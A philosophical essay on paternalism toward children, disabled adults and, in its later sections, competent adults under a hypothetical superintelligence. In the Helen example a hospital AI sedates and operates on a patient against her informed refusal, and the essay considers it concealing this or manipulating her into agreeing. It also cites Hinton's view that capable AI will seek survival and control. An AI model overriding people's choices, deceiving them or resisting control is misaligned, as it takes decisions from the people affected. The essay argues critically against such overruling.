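On his view, a fixed age protects the young because the authority over them ends then, whether or not they are ready. Society chooses the age by considering how mature most people will be when they reach it, but after that a person needs only the minimal competence that nearly all adults have. Teachers can therefore have the highest ambitions for their pupils without having a reason to keep them in school until they fulfil those ambitions.

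Franklin-Hall's defence of a stricter standard for the young would be hard to extend to the old. One might worry that it applies to them too, since they have already had their chance to make a life, and he admits that overruling someone may matter less when her remaining projects are less central to who she is. But some people do their most important work after others have retired, and he quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compares the end of life to "the final scene of a play". Losing one's freedom in old age also does not prepare one for anything.

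### A child who will not reach adulthood

A child who will die before adulthood can't benefit from the promise of later authority. Franklin-Hall says that a competent adolescent with a very short life expectancy should get an adult's authority sooner than his peers, because he isn't at the beginning of his life.

Suppose two 15-year-old boys are equally sensible and both want to leave school to play in a band. One is healthy, and the other has an incurable illness and will die within a year. The healthy boy's parents can tell him to wait until he is an adult, but the other boy will not live that long, and most people would let him leave. The view that paternalism is justified by protecting children's interests supports the same conclusion, since school does little for someone who will never use what he learns there.

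The two views have different implications if the dying boy makes a bad decision. Suppose he can't stand the clinic, so he refuses a drug that would give him four more good months. An adult may refuse for that reason, and on Franklin-Hall's account the boy may too. A parent who thinks only of the boy's interests would weigh the four months against his misery at the clinic, and might well insist on the drug.

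The exception is plausible only where no available treatment would let the teenager live to adulthood, a limit Franklin-Hall doesn't discuss. The 15-year-old with leukaemia whom Mr Justice Ward overruled had an excellent chance of remission if he accepted blood, so whether he was near the beginning or the end of his life depended on the decision itself. If the short life expectancy that results from refusing treatment gave a teenager the right to refuse it, any gravely ill teenager could acquire an adult's authority just by refusing.

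A dying six-year-old who refuses her pain medicine is a harder case for most theories. She isn't competent, so Franklin-Hall's exception doesn't apply to her, and the caretaker thesis can't justify overriding her refusal to protect a future adult, because she won't live to adulthood. But her parents keep their authority after the prognosis, since she still doesn't understand what the medicine does.

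The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood* describes a similar difficulty about why children matter morally. Some philosophers say that children matter because they can develop the capacities of adults, which leaves it unclear why a child who will die before adulthood matters. Others say she matters because she is human, because of her relationships, or because her life can go well or badly for her now. The last reason also explains why her parents should give her the medicine.

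A terminal prognosis takes away many of the ordinary reasons for interfering with a child's choices. Parents make a healthy child wear braces so that she will have straight teeth at 20, and practice long division so that she can do algebra later. A dying child's parents don't have these reasons, so they should probably overrule her less than they would a healthy child of the same age, even though she is no more competent.

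A dying child may also understand more than adults expect. The encyclopedia cites the anthropologist Myra Bluebond-Langner, who found that young children can come to terms with their approaching death, and may even help their parents avoid talking about it. A child who knows she is dying may still be unable to judge a treatment, but age is probably a worse guide to what she understands than to what her healthy classmates understand. Adults now often give terminally ill children a significant say in their treatment.

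### An adult who will not become independent

Imagine Tom, a 35-year-old man who has had an intellectual disability since birth. He works in a café and has loved the same woman for ten years. He can't grasp that a loan has to be paid back, however patiently his sister explains it.

If incompetence justifies paternalism, Tom's sister should be allowed to decide about loans for him for as long as he lives. Franklin-Hall disagrees with those who would go further and give Tom only a 13-year-old's freedoms because he has the "mental age" of a 13-year-old. A 13-year-old's parents may choose which town she lives in because she will choose for herself later, but if Tom's sister chooses where he lives, he may never get to choose. Because Tom is in the middle of his life, Franklin-Hall thinks we should be very reluctant to overrule him and should help him direct his life as far as he can.

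This reverses the Standard View that two people with the same abilities should have the same freedom. It is convincing about where Tom lives and whom he loves, but less so about a heart operation that neither he nor the 13-year-old can understand. Somebody has to make that decision for both of them, and we can't determine who from Tom's stage of life.

### From guardianship to supported decision-making

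The law used to deal with people like Tom mainly by appointing a guardian, who could decide nearly everything for them. But Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, requires states to recognize that people with disabilities have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others" and to give them the support they may need to exercise it.

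In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, holds that states may never take away a person's legal capacity (the power to hold rights and act on them) because the person lacks mental capacity (skill at making decisions). States therefore may not remove legal capacity because of a person's diagnosis, because of their bad choices, or because they fail a test of whether they can understand and weigh information, such as the one doctors and judges use under the Mental Capacity Act. The Committee objects that states apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way and wrongly assume that the tests can measure the inner workings of the mind.

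The Committee wants supported decision-making instead. Tom would choose people he trusts to explain things and help him communicate, and he could dismiss them whenever he liked. He would make the decision himself, and he would have "the right to take risks and make mistakes". If nobody could find out what he wanted even after significant efforts, others would have to act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences rather than on what they thought best for him.

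The Committee's *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) made the position stricter by changing an "and" to an "or". Originally, a system counted as substitute decision-making only if it did all three of the following: took away a person's legal capacity, allowed someone else to appoint the decision-maker, and based decisions on the person's objective best interests. Since the correction, any one of these features is enough.

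The Committee doesn't extend all of this to children. It notes that under Article 7 of the same treaty, a disabled child's best interests must be a primary consideration, and her views count according to her age and maturity. So the Committee rejects a best-interests standard for Tom but accepts one for a 13-year-old who understands as much as he does. Franklin-Hall's account would explain this difference fairly well, but the appeal to incompetence can't explain it.

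Other authorities have made similar changes. *Paradigm shifts in mental health legislation* compares two World Health Organization guides. In 2006 the WHO accepted a substitute's decisions when a patient lacked capacity, but by 2023 it presumed that everyone has legal capacity. Spain reformed its civil law in 2021, although *Supported Decision-Making Inventory* reports that paternalistic habits persist in everyday practice. Nearly 40 American states now recognise supported decision-making in legislation, according to *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline*.

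### States and scholars who resist

Several governments accepted the treaty only on their own reading of it. *Reservations and Declarations* records Australia's view that others may decide for a person where necessary, as a last resort and with safeguards. *Get Well Enough to Make the Right Decision for Themselves*, an article about clinicians who treat serious mental illness, reports that the Netherlands, Norway, France and Canada have also reserved the right to use substitute decision-makers. In 2025 the UN Committee invited Canada to withdraw its declaration and reservation. The UN itself is divided, and *Psychiatric Advance Directives* notes dissenting opinions from the Human Rights Committee and the subcommittee on the prevention of torture.

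Scholten and Gather (2017), in *Conflicting Interpretations or Conflicting Opinions?*, describe the practice that the Committee wants to abolish, in which a substitute is supposed to choose what a patient who can't make a decision would have chosen if he were competent. In *Adverse consequences of article 12 of the UN Convention* (2018), they argue that abolishing it would harm people with mental disabilities. Their standard works well for a woman with psychosis whose family know what she wants when she is well. It hardly works for Tom, because nobody knows what he would choose without his disability. Grill found the same problem with children, who have no earlier competent self to consult. The Committee's standard suits Tom better in this respect, since it depends on what he actually likes, which anyone who knows him can say.

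But the Committee's standard is hard to apply to Tom's loan. A man at the café offers him money for a motorbike, and Tom is eager to sign. If his will is decisive, his supporters have to let him. They could object that he thinks the money is a present, so stopping him would be soft paternalism, like stopping Mill's man on the bridge. That seems right, but someone first has to judge that Tom hasn't understood, and the Committee forbids using that judgment to take away his legal capacity.

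Support and substitution may not be sharply opposed. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* reports that an Australian Royal Commission rejected the idea that support stops at a threshold of mental capacity. The Commission and the British Medical Association both treat some decisions made on a person's behalf as a form of support. This is sensible for someone who can't communicate at all, but it could let a guardian keep making decisions as before and call it support. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* points out that the Committee never precisely defines "best interests" or "will and preferences", which makes this relabelling easier.

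### The position in 2025 and 2026

The Committee hasn't softened its position. *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (International Disability Alliance, 2025) contains ten of its reviews from that year, including those of Finland, Canada, the European Union and Viet Nam. The Committee called for supported decision-making in every one. It was concerned, for example, that many people in Finland were still under guardianship.

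Ireland has tried to abolish adult wardship, under which a court treated an adult as unable to make any decision and appointed a "committee", often one person, to manage her affairs. An Act of 2015, in force since April 2023, gave the High Court three years to review and discharge every adult ward. According to Irish Legal News' *Adult wardship system to continue past phase-out deadline*, almost three quarters of the 2,173 people in wardship at the start were still wards in November 2025. Parliament has since allowed extensions, and the last cases must end by 25 October 2027.

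The Law Society of Ireland's *Capacity Act set 'impossible' deadlines* (2026) reports what happened to the 737 adults whom the court had discharged by May 2026. About 50 had full capacity and needed no support, so a court had been controlling the lives of people who could run their own. About 100 got a co-decision-maker, who decides jointly with them. Nearly four in five got a representative to decide for them. Representatives have less freedom than the old committees because they must give effect to the person's will and preferences as far as practicable. But a court appoints them, and the UN Committee would still consider them substitute decision-makers.

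Many wards and families didn't want to leave the old system. A senior judge told The Irish Times (2025) that he opposed making them leave, because it was "pretty incongruous" to force people to recover their autonomy. This is a fair point, since forcing a ward to leave for her own good would itself be paternalism. But after a court has decided everything for her for 20 years, she may not clearly understand what she is refusing.

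In 2026 the Irish Supreme Court ruled on the new Act for the first time, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) reports. A young woman the judge called Ava was leaving wardship, and a lower court had appointed a representative for her from an official panel. Her half-sister wanted the role for personal welfare decisions. There was some evidence that Ava disagreed with the instructions her committee had given the solicitor. The court held that Ava couldn't have a separate lawyer, since the law still treated her as unable to instruct one. But it also held that her committee had to find out what she wanted, as far as possible, and tell the court.

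### Which grounds need an end date

Incompetence can justify authority for as long as the incompetence lasts. Most children outgrow it, but the justification doesn't depend on that. If Tom's sister may refuse a loan on his behalf today because he can't understand it, she may also do so when he is 60 if he still can't. At most, she owes it to him to check whether he has learned to understand such loans.

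Interest protection can also justify authority that never ends, though less easily. Unlike some rules for children, a rule that binds Tom for life never gives him more freedom later, so it has to do him more good to justify restricting him. The dying child has no later freedom to gain either, and her parents should interfere mainly to make her remaining time better.

The caretaker thesis is about keeping a child's self-determination safe for later, so it does not apply to someone who will never become a self-determining adult. Franklin-Hall justifies restrictions by the authority people later gain over their own lives, so his argument counts against restricting someone who will never gain it. Anyone who overrules Tom or the dying six-year-old needs another justification.

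It is less clear whether the appeal to a settled will makes authority temporary. If authority requires only that a person's choices aren't yet her own, someone who never develops a standpoint of her own could remain under it for life. But Schapiro also holds that adults have a duty to bring childhood to an end, and that their rule is no better than rule by instinct unless it leads the child toward governing herself. On a strict reading of this duty, adults have authority only because they are leading the child toward self-government, so they have none over someone who can never achieve it. On a looser reading, the duty only concerns how adults use authority they already have, so they may keep it but must help her govern herself as far as she can. Schapiro's argument about instinct supports the strict reading, though on that reading no one would be entitled, on this ground, to decide for a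 person with a profound disability.

That dispute matters less for Tom than it might seem, because a person can have a settled will without being very competent. Tom can't follow a loan agreement, but he has wanted the same job and the same woman for ten years, so his will is more settled than most people's at 18. On this ground, his sister has no authority over either choice.

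## Applying the grounds to competent adults under a superintelligence

Tom's sister may turn down a loan for him because she understands loans and he doesn't. Most adults know nobody who is that far ahead of them in everything. A superintelligence would be, because it is by definition an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including judging what is good for them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, predicts that people will fail to understand some of what AI tells them, just as rats fail to understand prime numbers, according to ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026).

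### A parent as the model

Hinton wants superintelligent systems to treat us as a mother treats her baby. He summarized the relationship as "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Fortune, 2025). *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports the reasons he gave at a conference in August 2025. He expects any capable AI system to try to stay alive and gain control, so people can't count on dominating it. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts".

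According to Zhao (2025), Hinton also thinks an AI mother's care would be unconditional, and that a system able to rewrite its own code would keep it, as most mothers would. TechCentral.ie, which calls the metaphor sexist, quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that when someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really". He proposed it again in a lecture in Vienna in October 2026.

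Balogh has made a start with a small simulated world in which a "mother" network trains a "child" network to look after people who get thirsty. A veto then keeps the child from harmful actions whenever a harmless one is available, however large the reward for the harmful one. The networks with the veto did no avoidable harm in 486 trials. But Balogh defines harm by what happens to the person, and counts only two harms, poisoning someone and leaving a request for water unanswered for too long. Giving water to someone who has refused it doesn't count as harm, so a network could pass every trial without learning that a refusal matters.

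Hinton says little about refusals, understandably, because his main worry is survival. But a baby controls its mother only in a limited sense. Its crying gets her out of bed, and then she decides whether it needs milk or sleep. A system could be just as devoted to us and still overrule us constantly. A grown woman can't dismiss her mother from the role, but she doesn't need to, because her mother's authority over her ended years ago.

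Other writers who recommend a parent as the model have in mind one who lets children make small mistakes and withdraws support as they grow more competent. They want the superintelligence to hand decisions back as civilization matures. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, takes a similar picture from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, for whom a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act for herself. Rousse also cites the writer Brian Christian, who stresses that caregivers often act against what a person wants at the moment for the sake of her flourishing. Good parents do act this way, but overriding a person's wishes for her own good is paternalistic.

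Some people reverse the analogy and treat AI as the child. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses a version in which today's narrow systems are small children and a superintelligence is an adult. This version gives the system less authority over us, because a daughter who grows up to be much cleverer than her mother still has no right to run her mother's life.

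### Sparrow's reply

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that no amount of kindness would make the arrangement acceptable. He starts with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow relies on the republican theory of freedom, developed mainly by the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this theory, one person dominates another if she can interfere in his choices without having to take account of his interests or opinions, even if she never interferes. A kind owner may let his dog roam the house, but he can end that freedom whenever he likes.

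Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power over us would be arbitrary even if it interfered only for our good, because power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its use and stop it when they aren't convinced. Citizens can vote a government out or, as a last resort, overthrow it, but they couldn't do that to a system clever enough to defeat every attempt to limit it. He admits that a system that could never want to harm us would be a hard case for republican ideas. But he doubts that anyone could build one, and making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent.

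Parents have a great deal of power over a two-year-old, who can't contest it, and we don't usually object. A republican can say that courts and social workers keep parents in check, whereas nobody could check a superintelligence. This is a strong argument against building one, and it would apply even if the system never overruled anyone. But because the argument is about having power, it leaves open whether using that power on a particular occasion could be justified.

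Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, worry about a slightly different prospect, life in a "well-curated moral zoo". They imagine machines that are ethically better than us and discourage our lapses, such as favoring our own tribes over strangers. Some of this would prevent harm to other people, which Mill accepted as a reason to interfere. It would be paternalism only where the machines restricted us for our own good.

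### What developers' rules say about adults and minors

AI developers have already had to decide how far their systems should protect users from themselves. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, models should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, including her freedom to explore ideas, and should not help her hide dangerous behavior from her caregivers. If the company's software can't determine whether a user is an adult, she gets the teenage version of ChatGPT until she proves her age.

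Anthropic restricts its Claude app to adults. Under the constitution it published for its models in January 2026, a model should weigh an adult's welfare against her autonomy, and generally lean toward autonomy, when she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself.

Both companies draw the line at adulthood, as most people do, so their rules are stricter for a 16-year-old who reasons well than for a rash man of 42. But the rules mostly concern what a model will help with or talk about. Declining to help someone is much milder than stopping her, although Quong would call it paternalistic if the reason were a low opinion of her judgment. Neither company claims that its models may overrule adults because the models have better judgment.

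### A singer who refuses an operation

Helen, a hypothetical translator of 50 who has sung in the same choir for 20 years, has a tumor in her throat. An operation would almost certainly cure it but would ruin her singing voice. Without the operation, she will probably die within three years. She understands this, thinks about it for a month, and refuses. The system that runs the hospital aims only at what is good for her, and it is right far more often than people are about what makes their lives go well. It predicts that she would get used to losing her singing voice and have 25 good years. It has her sedated, and a robot removes the tumor.

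To give paternalism its best chance, we can set aside the obvious questions about who built the system, who profits from it and how it came by its record. If a ground can't justify the operation even on these assumptions, making the system more intelligent won't change that.

Helen's choice is informed and voluntary, so overruling it is hard paternalism. Someone might deny that it is informed, because the system knows so much that she doesn't. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve the interests of ants. When a fungus spreads through the colonies, the humans can't explain infectious disease to the ants, let alone ask whether they want an antifungal. Conitzer thinks a superintelligence would probably have options that fit our concepts just as badly. In that case, anyone who refused would be ignorant in some way, and the system could treat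 all of us like Mill's man on the unsafe bridge.

But Mill's man lacks a simple fact that would make him turn back, whereas Helen knows the facts that matter to her, which are how long she would live and whether she could sing. English judges already let patients refuse drugs whose chemistry they don't understand, if they understand the likely consequences. If the system had a treatment whose effects it couldn't describe in terms Helen understood, she couldn't give informed consent to it either. She could sensibly refuse it because nobody could explain it to her.

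### Choosing worse than someone else

Helen is competent by any ordinary standard, but the system chooses better than she does. An appeal to incompetence can justify the operation only if incompetence means choosing worse than someone else would.

Godwin raised this problem without mentioning AI, by asking whether a group that chose better than typical adults would have authority over them. People have often claimed this kind of superiority, as colonial officials did over whole peoples and husbands did over their wives. Their critics could usually answer that the claim was false, so they didn't need a principle to explain what would follow if it were true. Critics of a superintelligence's authority couldn't give that answer, because it really would choose better.

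The usual reply is that competence is a threshold. If Helen understood her options on Monday and the hospital installs the system on Tuesday, she understands them just as well on Tuesday. Her right to refuse depended on meeting a standard, and she still meets it. On this view, the two-year-old is below the threshold, Helen is above it, and it doesn't matter how far above it the system is.

Godwin would ask why the threshold should be where it is. That is hard to answer, because many thresholds move when a better alternative appears. We let people drive if their eyesight meets a certain standard, partly because somebody has to drive. If driverless cars became far safer than the best human driver, a government could reasonably stop issuing licenses. A threshold for running one's own life would move in the same way if its purpose were to keep the number of mistakes acceptably low, because mistakes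 that used to be unavoidable would seem careless once a superintelligence could prevent them.

The threshold therefore has to measure something other than success, and a better candidate is whether a person can understand her options and form a view about them that she can explain and stand by. She needs this ability to have a say at all, and someone else's superior judgment doesn't make it harder to have. Citizens don't lose the vote when political scientists get better at predicting the effects of policies. But anyone who defends this threshold has given up the idea that adults decide for themselves because they decide well. Like Darwall, they think adults have authority over their own lives, and they use competence only to determine who has it.

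Even a low threshold for competence could fail to protect Helen if the system also decided whether she met it. A superintelligence would notice every time she was tired, frightened or swayed by the order in which a doctor had listed her options. Few people make important decisions without some influence of this kind. If each one made her incompetent for that decision, she would keep a general right to decide for herself but could rarely use it. The safeguards in the Mental Capacity Act, such as the presumption of capacity and the rule that an unwise decision is not enough to rebut it, would matter more when the assessor is this perceptive. It would also be wise to have someone other than the system assess her competence.

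### Judging adults' wills by a higher standard

Schapiro would ask whether the refusal is Helen's own, and it clearly is. She has arranged her evenings around the choir for 20 years and knows what she would give up for it. The system's intelligence does not make her will less settled.

Attributing a choice to someone doesn't require her to be as unified as the most unified agent around. A defender of the operation could argue for that higher standard, since a superintelligence might have no conflicting desires and might act on principles it could state for every occasion. Helen can't explain why singing matters so much and keeps eating biscuits she has sworn off, so she might look to it much as a toddler looks to her. But by that standard no human being would have a settled will. That includes parents, who would then lack what was supposed to set them apart from their children.

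The operation would also break Schapiro's rules for using authority, because sedating Helen does not lead her toward governing herself or give her reasons she could adopt as her own.

A superintelligence might not need a sedative to overrule Helen. If adults' preferences depend on context as heavily as Grill thinks, it might know which words would make her agree. Mill allowed others to reason and plead with a person, but he could assume that she was able to keep refusing. If the system can find words that work on anyone, Helen's agreement is weak evidence of her will. Choosing words because they work, and not because they inform her, would be a less obvious way of overruling her.

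### What accuracy can and cannot buy

Interest protection is the ground that applies most easily to Helen, since she has interests whether or not she is a child. The following numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose that overruling a refusal is worth 10 to the person if the system is right about her good, and costs her 10 if it is wrong. Let q be the probability that it is right when it disagrees with her, and let L be the cost to her of losing the liberty to decide. The expected benefit of overruling her is

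10q − 10(1 − q) − L = 20q − 10 − L,

so it pays to interfere when 20q − 10 > L.

If L is 5, the system has to be right more than 75% of the time. If L is 10, it would have to be right more than 100% of the time, so interfering is never worthwhile. An official who is right only half the time produces no benefit on average to offset L. Mill had roughly this kind of official in mind when he warned that when the public interferes, it usually does so wrongly and in the wrong place.

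The system overrules people only when it disagrees with them, so the relevant accuracy is its accuracy in those cases, which is lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose it is right in 95% of medical decisions and patients are right in 85%, with their errors unrelated. In 2,000 decisions with two options each, they will disagree 370 times. The system will be right in 285 of these and the patient in 85, so q is only about 0.77, which is barely enough if L is 5. Patients who refuse may also be right more often than this, since people who go against strong medical advice often have a reason that isn't in their records.

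A better system, one that was right 99% of the time, would overcome this problem by raising q to about 0.95. As q approaches 1, Mill's objection about error disappears, and only L remains to weigh against the benefit.

So what L measures matters a great deal. Godwin suggests that the main harm of paternalism may be the anguish and humiliation of having one's will overridden. This explains well why children have a complaint too. But a superintelligence could make that harm very small by operating while Helen was asleep, blaming an infection for the loss of her voice, and never letting her find out. L would then be close to zero, and the sum would favor interfering whenever the system was even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Most people would think it had wronged her more by hiding what it did. If they are right, part of the wrong in overruling her doesn't depend on her having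 a bad experience.

A fixed L also fails in the cases where people care most about their right to refuse. If the operation is worth 100 instead of 10, and does 100 worth of harm if the system is wrong, interfering does more good than harm when 200q − 100 > L. With L at 10, the system needs to be right only slightly more than 55% of the time. A fixed L would therefore protect people's choice of breakfast but not their refusal of an operation, which is roughly the reverse of how the law treats adults. To protect Helen, L has to grow with the stakes. If it is always at least as large as the possible gain, no degree of accuracy is enough. But L then expresses the claim that the decision belongs to her, rather than an ordinary loss to be weighed against the gain.

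Brighouse's version of interest protection gives Helen even less security. He thinks adults have agency rights partly because it is hard to design an institution that would look after them better than they look after themselves, but the system in Helen's hospital does look after them better. He also argues that a life goes better for someone who identifies with it, and that people mostly identify with what they have chosen. This helps Helen somewhat, but an accurate system would already have included that effect in its prediction of 25 good years.

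Helen can still question what the system is right about. She has the facts right and would rather have three years with singing than 25 without it. If the system measures her welfare by her own values, an informed refusal like hers is excellent evidence of those values, so the system should seldom disagree with it. If it uses some other standard, she may reasonably ask who chose that standard. She may still be wrong, because people are poor judges of how they will adapt to a loss. But a prediction that she will adapt is about how she will feel afterwards, and she may think other things matter too.

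### Who would later consent

The system could say that Helen will thank it for overruling her, and she probably would. At 60, with a garden and a grandson, she might be appalled that she nearly died for a choir. Dworkin used the prospect of such approval to limit what parents may do to children. It is a much weaker reason for overruling Helen, because she has a considered view now. VanDeVeer's test is whether a person would have consented if nothing had impaired her judgment. Helen's judgment is unimpaired and she refuses, so overruling her fails the test.

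Her approval would also count for less than a grown child's. Ana's parents could influence what she came to value, but she had a temperament of her own and might have ended up resenting them. A superintelligence that ran the hospital might also choose the patient's rehabilitation, recommend what she reads and talk to her every evening. It could turn nearly anyone into someone glad of what it had done. In Schroeder's terms, it would win every bet on her later approval, because it would shape the person who settled the bet. Her gratitude would count for something only if she could still condemn the operation and the system had left that judgment to her.

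Perhaps the system should ask what Helen would want if she understood everything that it understands. In one of Conitzer's stories, a human Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would probably like some of their number to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly, so humans build the spaceship. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want in such cases. An ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant. The same problem arose for the grown-up version of a two-year-old, and a Helen with a superintelligence's understanding might be nearly as remote from the actual Helen.

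Some researchers would have a system keep as many options open for people as it can, rather than guess what they want. This resembles a child's right to an open future. But when people tried it in an autopilot, the aircraft sometimes hovered while the pilot was struggling to land, because landing closes off options. Marrying, having children and refusing surgery also close off options. A caretaker keeps a child's options open so that she can use them later as she likes, but an adult like Helen is already at the age when she should be using them.

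### Enhancement as an end to the system's authority

Parents can tell a teenager that she will decide for herself in a few years. Writers who want a superintelligence to hand decisions back as civilization matures are trying to make a similar promise, but they are making it to humanity, and Helen will die long before humanity matures. Her great-great-granddaughter's freedom doesn't compensate Helen for losing her own. Mill's defense of despotism over "barbarians" had the same defect, since most of the people living under the despotism would not be the ones who later became free.

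The promise would be better if the system could fulfill it for Helen herself. Suppose the system could enhance human minds, and told her that in ten years she would understand medicine as well as it does and then have full control of her life. Conitzer sets enhancement aside, but it would give the paternalism an end date, which both the caretaker thesis and Franklin-Hall's argument from life stages need.

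It wouldn't meet all of Franklin-Hall's conditions. He allows restrictions on a young person who has not yet taken up adult roles, and Helen took hers up 30 years ago. Taking charge of her for ten years would interrupt a life already under way, just as a government would if it took charge of everyone between 45 and 49. If Helen didn't want her mind enhanced, the system would have to overrule her about that too, and the person who got her freedom back would then be largely the system's creation. And if she had to match a system that kept improving before she could be free, she might never be free.

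The argument is stronger for people born later. Franklin-Hall accepts that a very long-lived species might have a very long apprenticeship. So if enhanced people lived for a thousand years and nobody took up adult roles before the age of 60, a superintelligence might be entitled to treat a 50-year-old somewhat as we treat a 16-year-old. The standard for release would have to be fixed, everyone would have to reach it as a matter of course, and the long apprenticeship would have to do them good. This would extend paternalism to people as competent as Helen, but not to Helen herself or anyone else whose adult life has begun.

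### Whether the system could be like a parent

Schroeder thinks a parent is entitled to overrule a child because of their committed, forward-looking relationship. An AI system could have some of that relationship with an adult. If Helen had talked to the same assistant every day since she was 20, it would know her better than her husband does and would have influenced her about as much as he has. Nobody knows enough about AI to say whether it could be committed to her as a parent is to a child. Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts aims at a system that would at least act as if it had that commitment.

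Suppose the proposal succeeds completely, and the system loves Helen as a mother does. Suppose Helen also has a 75-year-old mother who loves her, knows her well and desperately wants her to have the operation. Her mother may beg, or refuse to speak to her for a week, but she may not have Helen sedated. In Darwall's example, parents may not even press broccoli on their middle-aged daughter. A parent's love is a reason to trust her with the care of a child, but it gives her no authority over an adult. Hinton's comparison seems to give a superintelligence such authority only because he casts us as babies, which assumes the difference in status that a ground for paternalism would have to establish.

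### The case for a little paternalism

A benevolent superintelligence may sometimes be justified in overruling a competent adult. Suppose a thousand people in Helen's position refuse the operation, and the system correctly predicts that 950 of them would later have been very glad of it. If it respects every refusal, those 950 people lose decades that they would have valued. We would think it monstrous to let 950 children die in this way, and death is as bad for an adult as it is for a child with the same number of years ahead. Anyone who thinks the system should respect every refusal has to accept these deaths in order to leave people in charge of their own lives.

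Defenders of limited paternalism can also ask for much less than the operation, such as a two-day wait before a fatal refusal takes effect, in case the patient is panicking. Godwin accepts something similar when she says we may take a gun from someone about to kill himself on impulse. Defenders can let the system enforce restraints that people have asked for in advance, as Odysseus did, which would help townsperson B avoid sugar. They can also allow rules that barely burden people and save many lives, such as seat belt laws. A more accurate system makes all these measures easier to justify because it would interfere with fewer people who didn't need it. Dworkin thought rational adults would agree to some such limits as a kind of insurance, and they would have more reason to agree if the system were nearly always right.

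This is a good case, and rejecting it entirely would mean rejecting seat-belt laws. The main difficulty is keeping the paternalism limited. A human official interferes rarely because he knows little and is busy. A superintelligence could find a small, worthwhile correction to almost everything Helen does, from her breakfast to her choice of friends. Each correction might affect her very little, but together they would take away her control over the direction of her life, which Franklin-Hall calls life authorship. L can't have the same value in the sum for the thousandth interference as for the first. So the system would have to count all its interferences together, and stop well before it ran out of corrections that were worthwhile on their own.

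Feinberg gave another reason to stop early. He warned that adults who are treated as children will in time become like children, because people who have lost the right to choose for themselves lose the power to judge and decide. He thought that even children shouldn't be treated as children beyond a certain point, or they would never learn to be responsible adults. If he was right, paternalism can create the incompetence that is used to justify it. Helen is above the threshold of competence when the system starts making her decisions. After 30 years of having nothing depend on her judgment, she may be below it, and the system could then truthfully say that she needs looking after. Mill thought a society that lets its members grow up as "mere children" has itself to blame. A system that made competent adults childish would be more at fault, and shouldn't gain authority over them by doing so.

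Rousse develops a similar worry, taking the term "human enfeeblement" from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell feared that we might forget how to run our own civilization and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse thinks we could lose something more basic, the ability to care about things. In Rousse's view, caring consists of skills that people keep only by using them, such as putting a vague concern into words or committing to a project that may fail. A system that always picked the best option for Helen would leave her with few occasions to use these skills, and she might never have joined a choir.

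Neither Feinberg nor Rousse has measured how much interference would do this damage, and the answer surely depends on the kind. Having to wear a seat belt, for example, does not make people childish. The worry also applies to advice that people are free to ignore, if they stop thinking for themselves because the advice is always right. It is therefore a better argument for leaving people plenty of real decisions than for never overruling them. A benevolent system would presumably let people make some mistakes for practice, as a sensible parent does. But the system would still decide which mistakes to allow. It would let Helen choose her own holidays but overrule her when she refused the operation.

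For an adult, the more natural limit is the one Mill set for the officer at the bridge. The system may make sure that Helen knows what she is refusing, and may tell her plainly that it thinks she is making a terrible mistake. If she shows signs of panic, it may ask her to wait until Thursday. If she waits and gives the same answer on Friday, the system has ruled out ignorance and panic, which justified the delay. It may still be right that she would be happier alive at 75 without her voice, but it has no further reason of that kind to overrule her.
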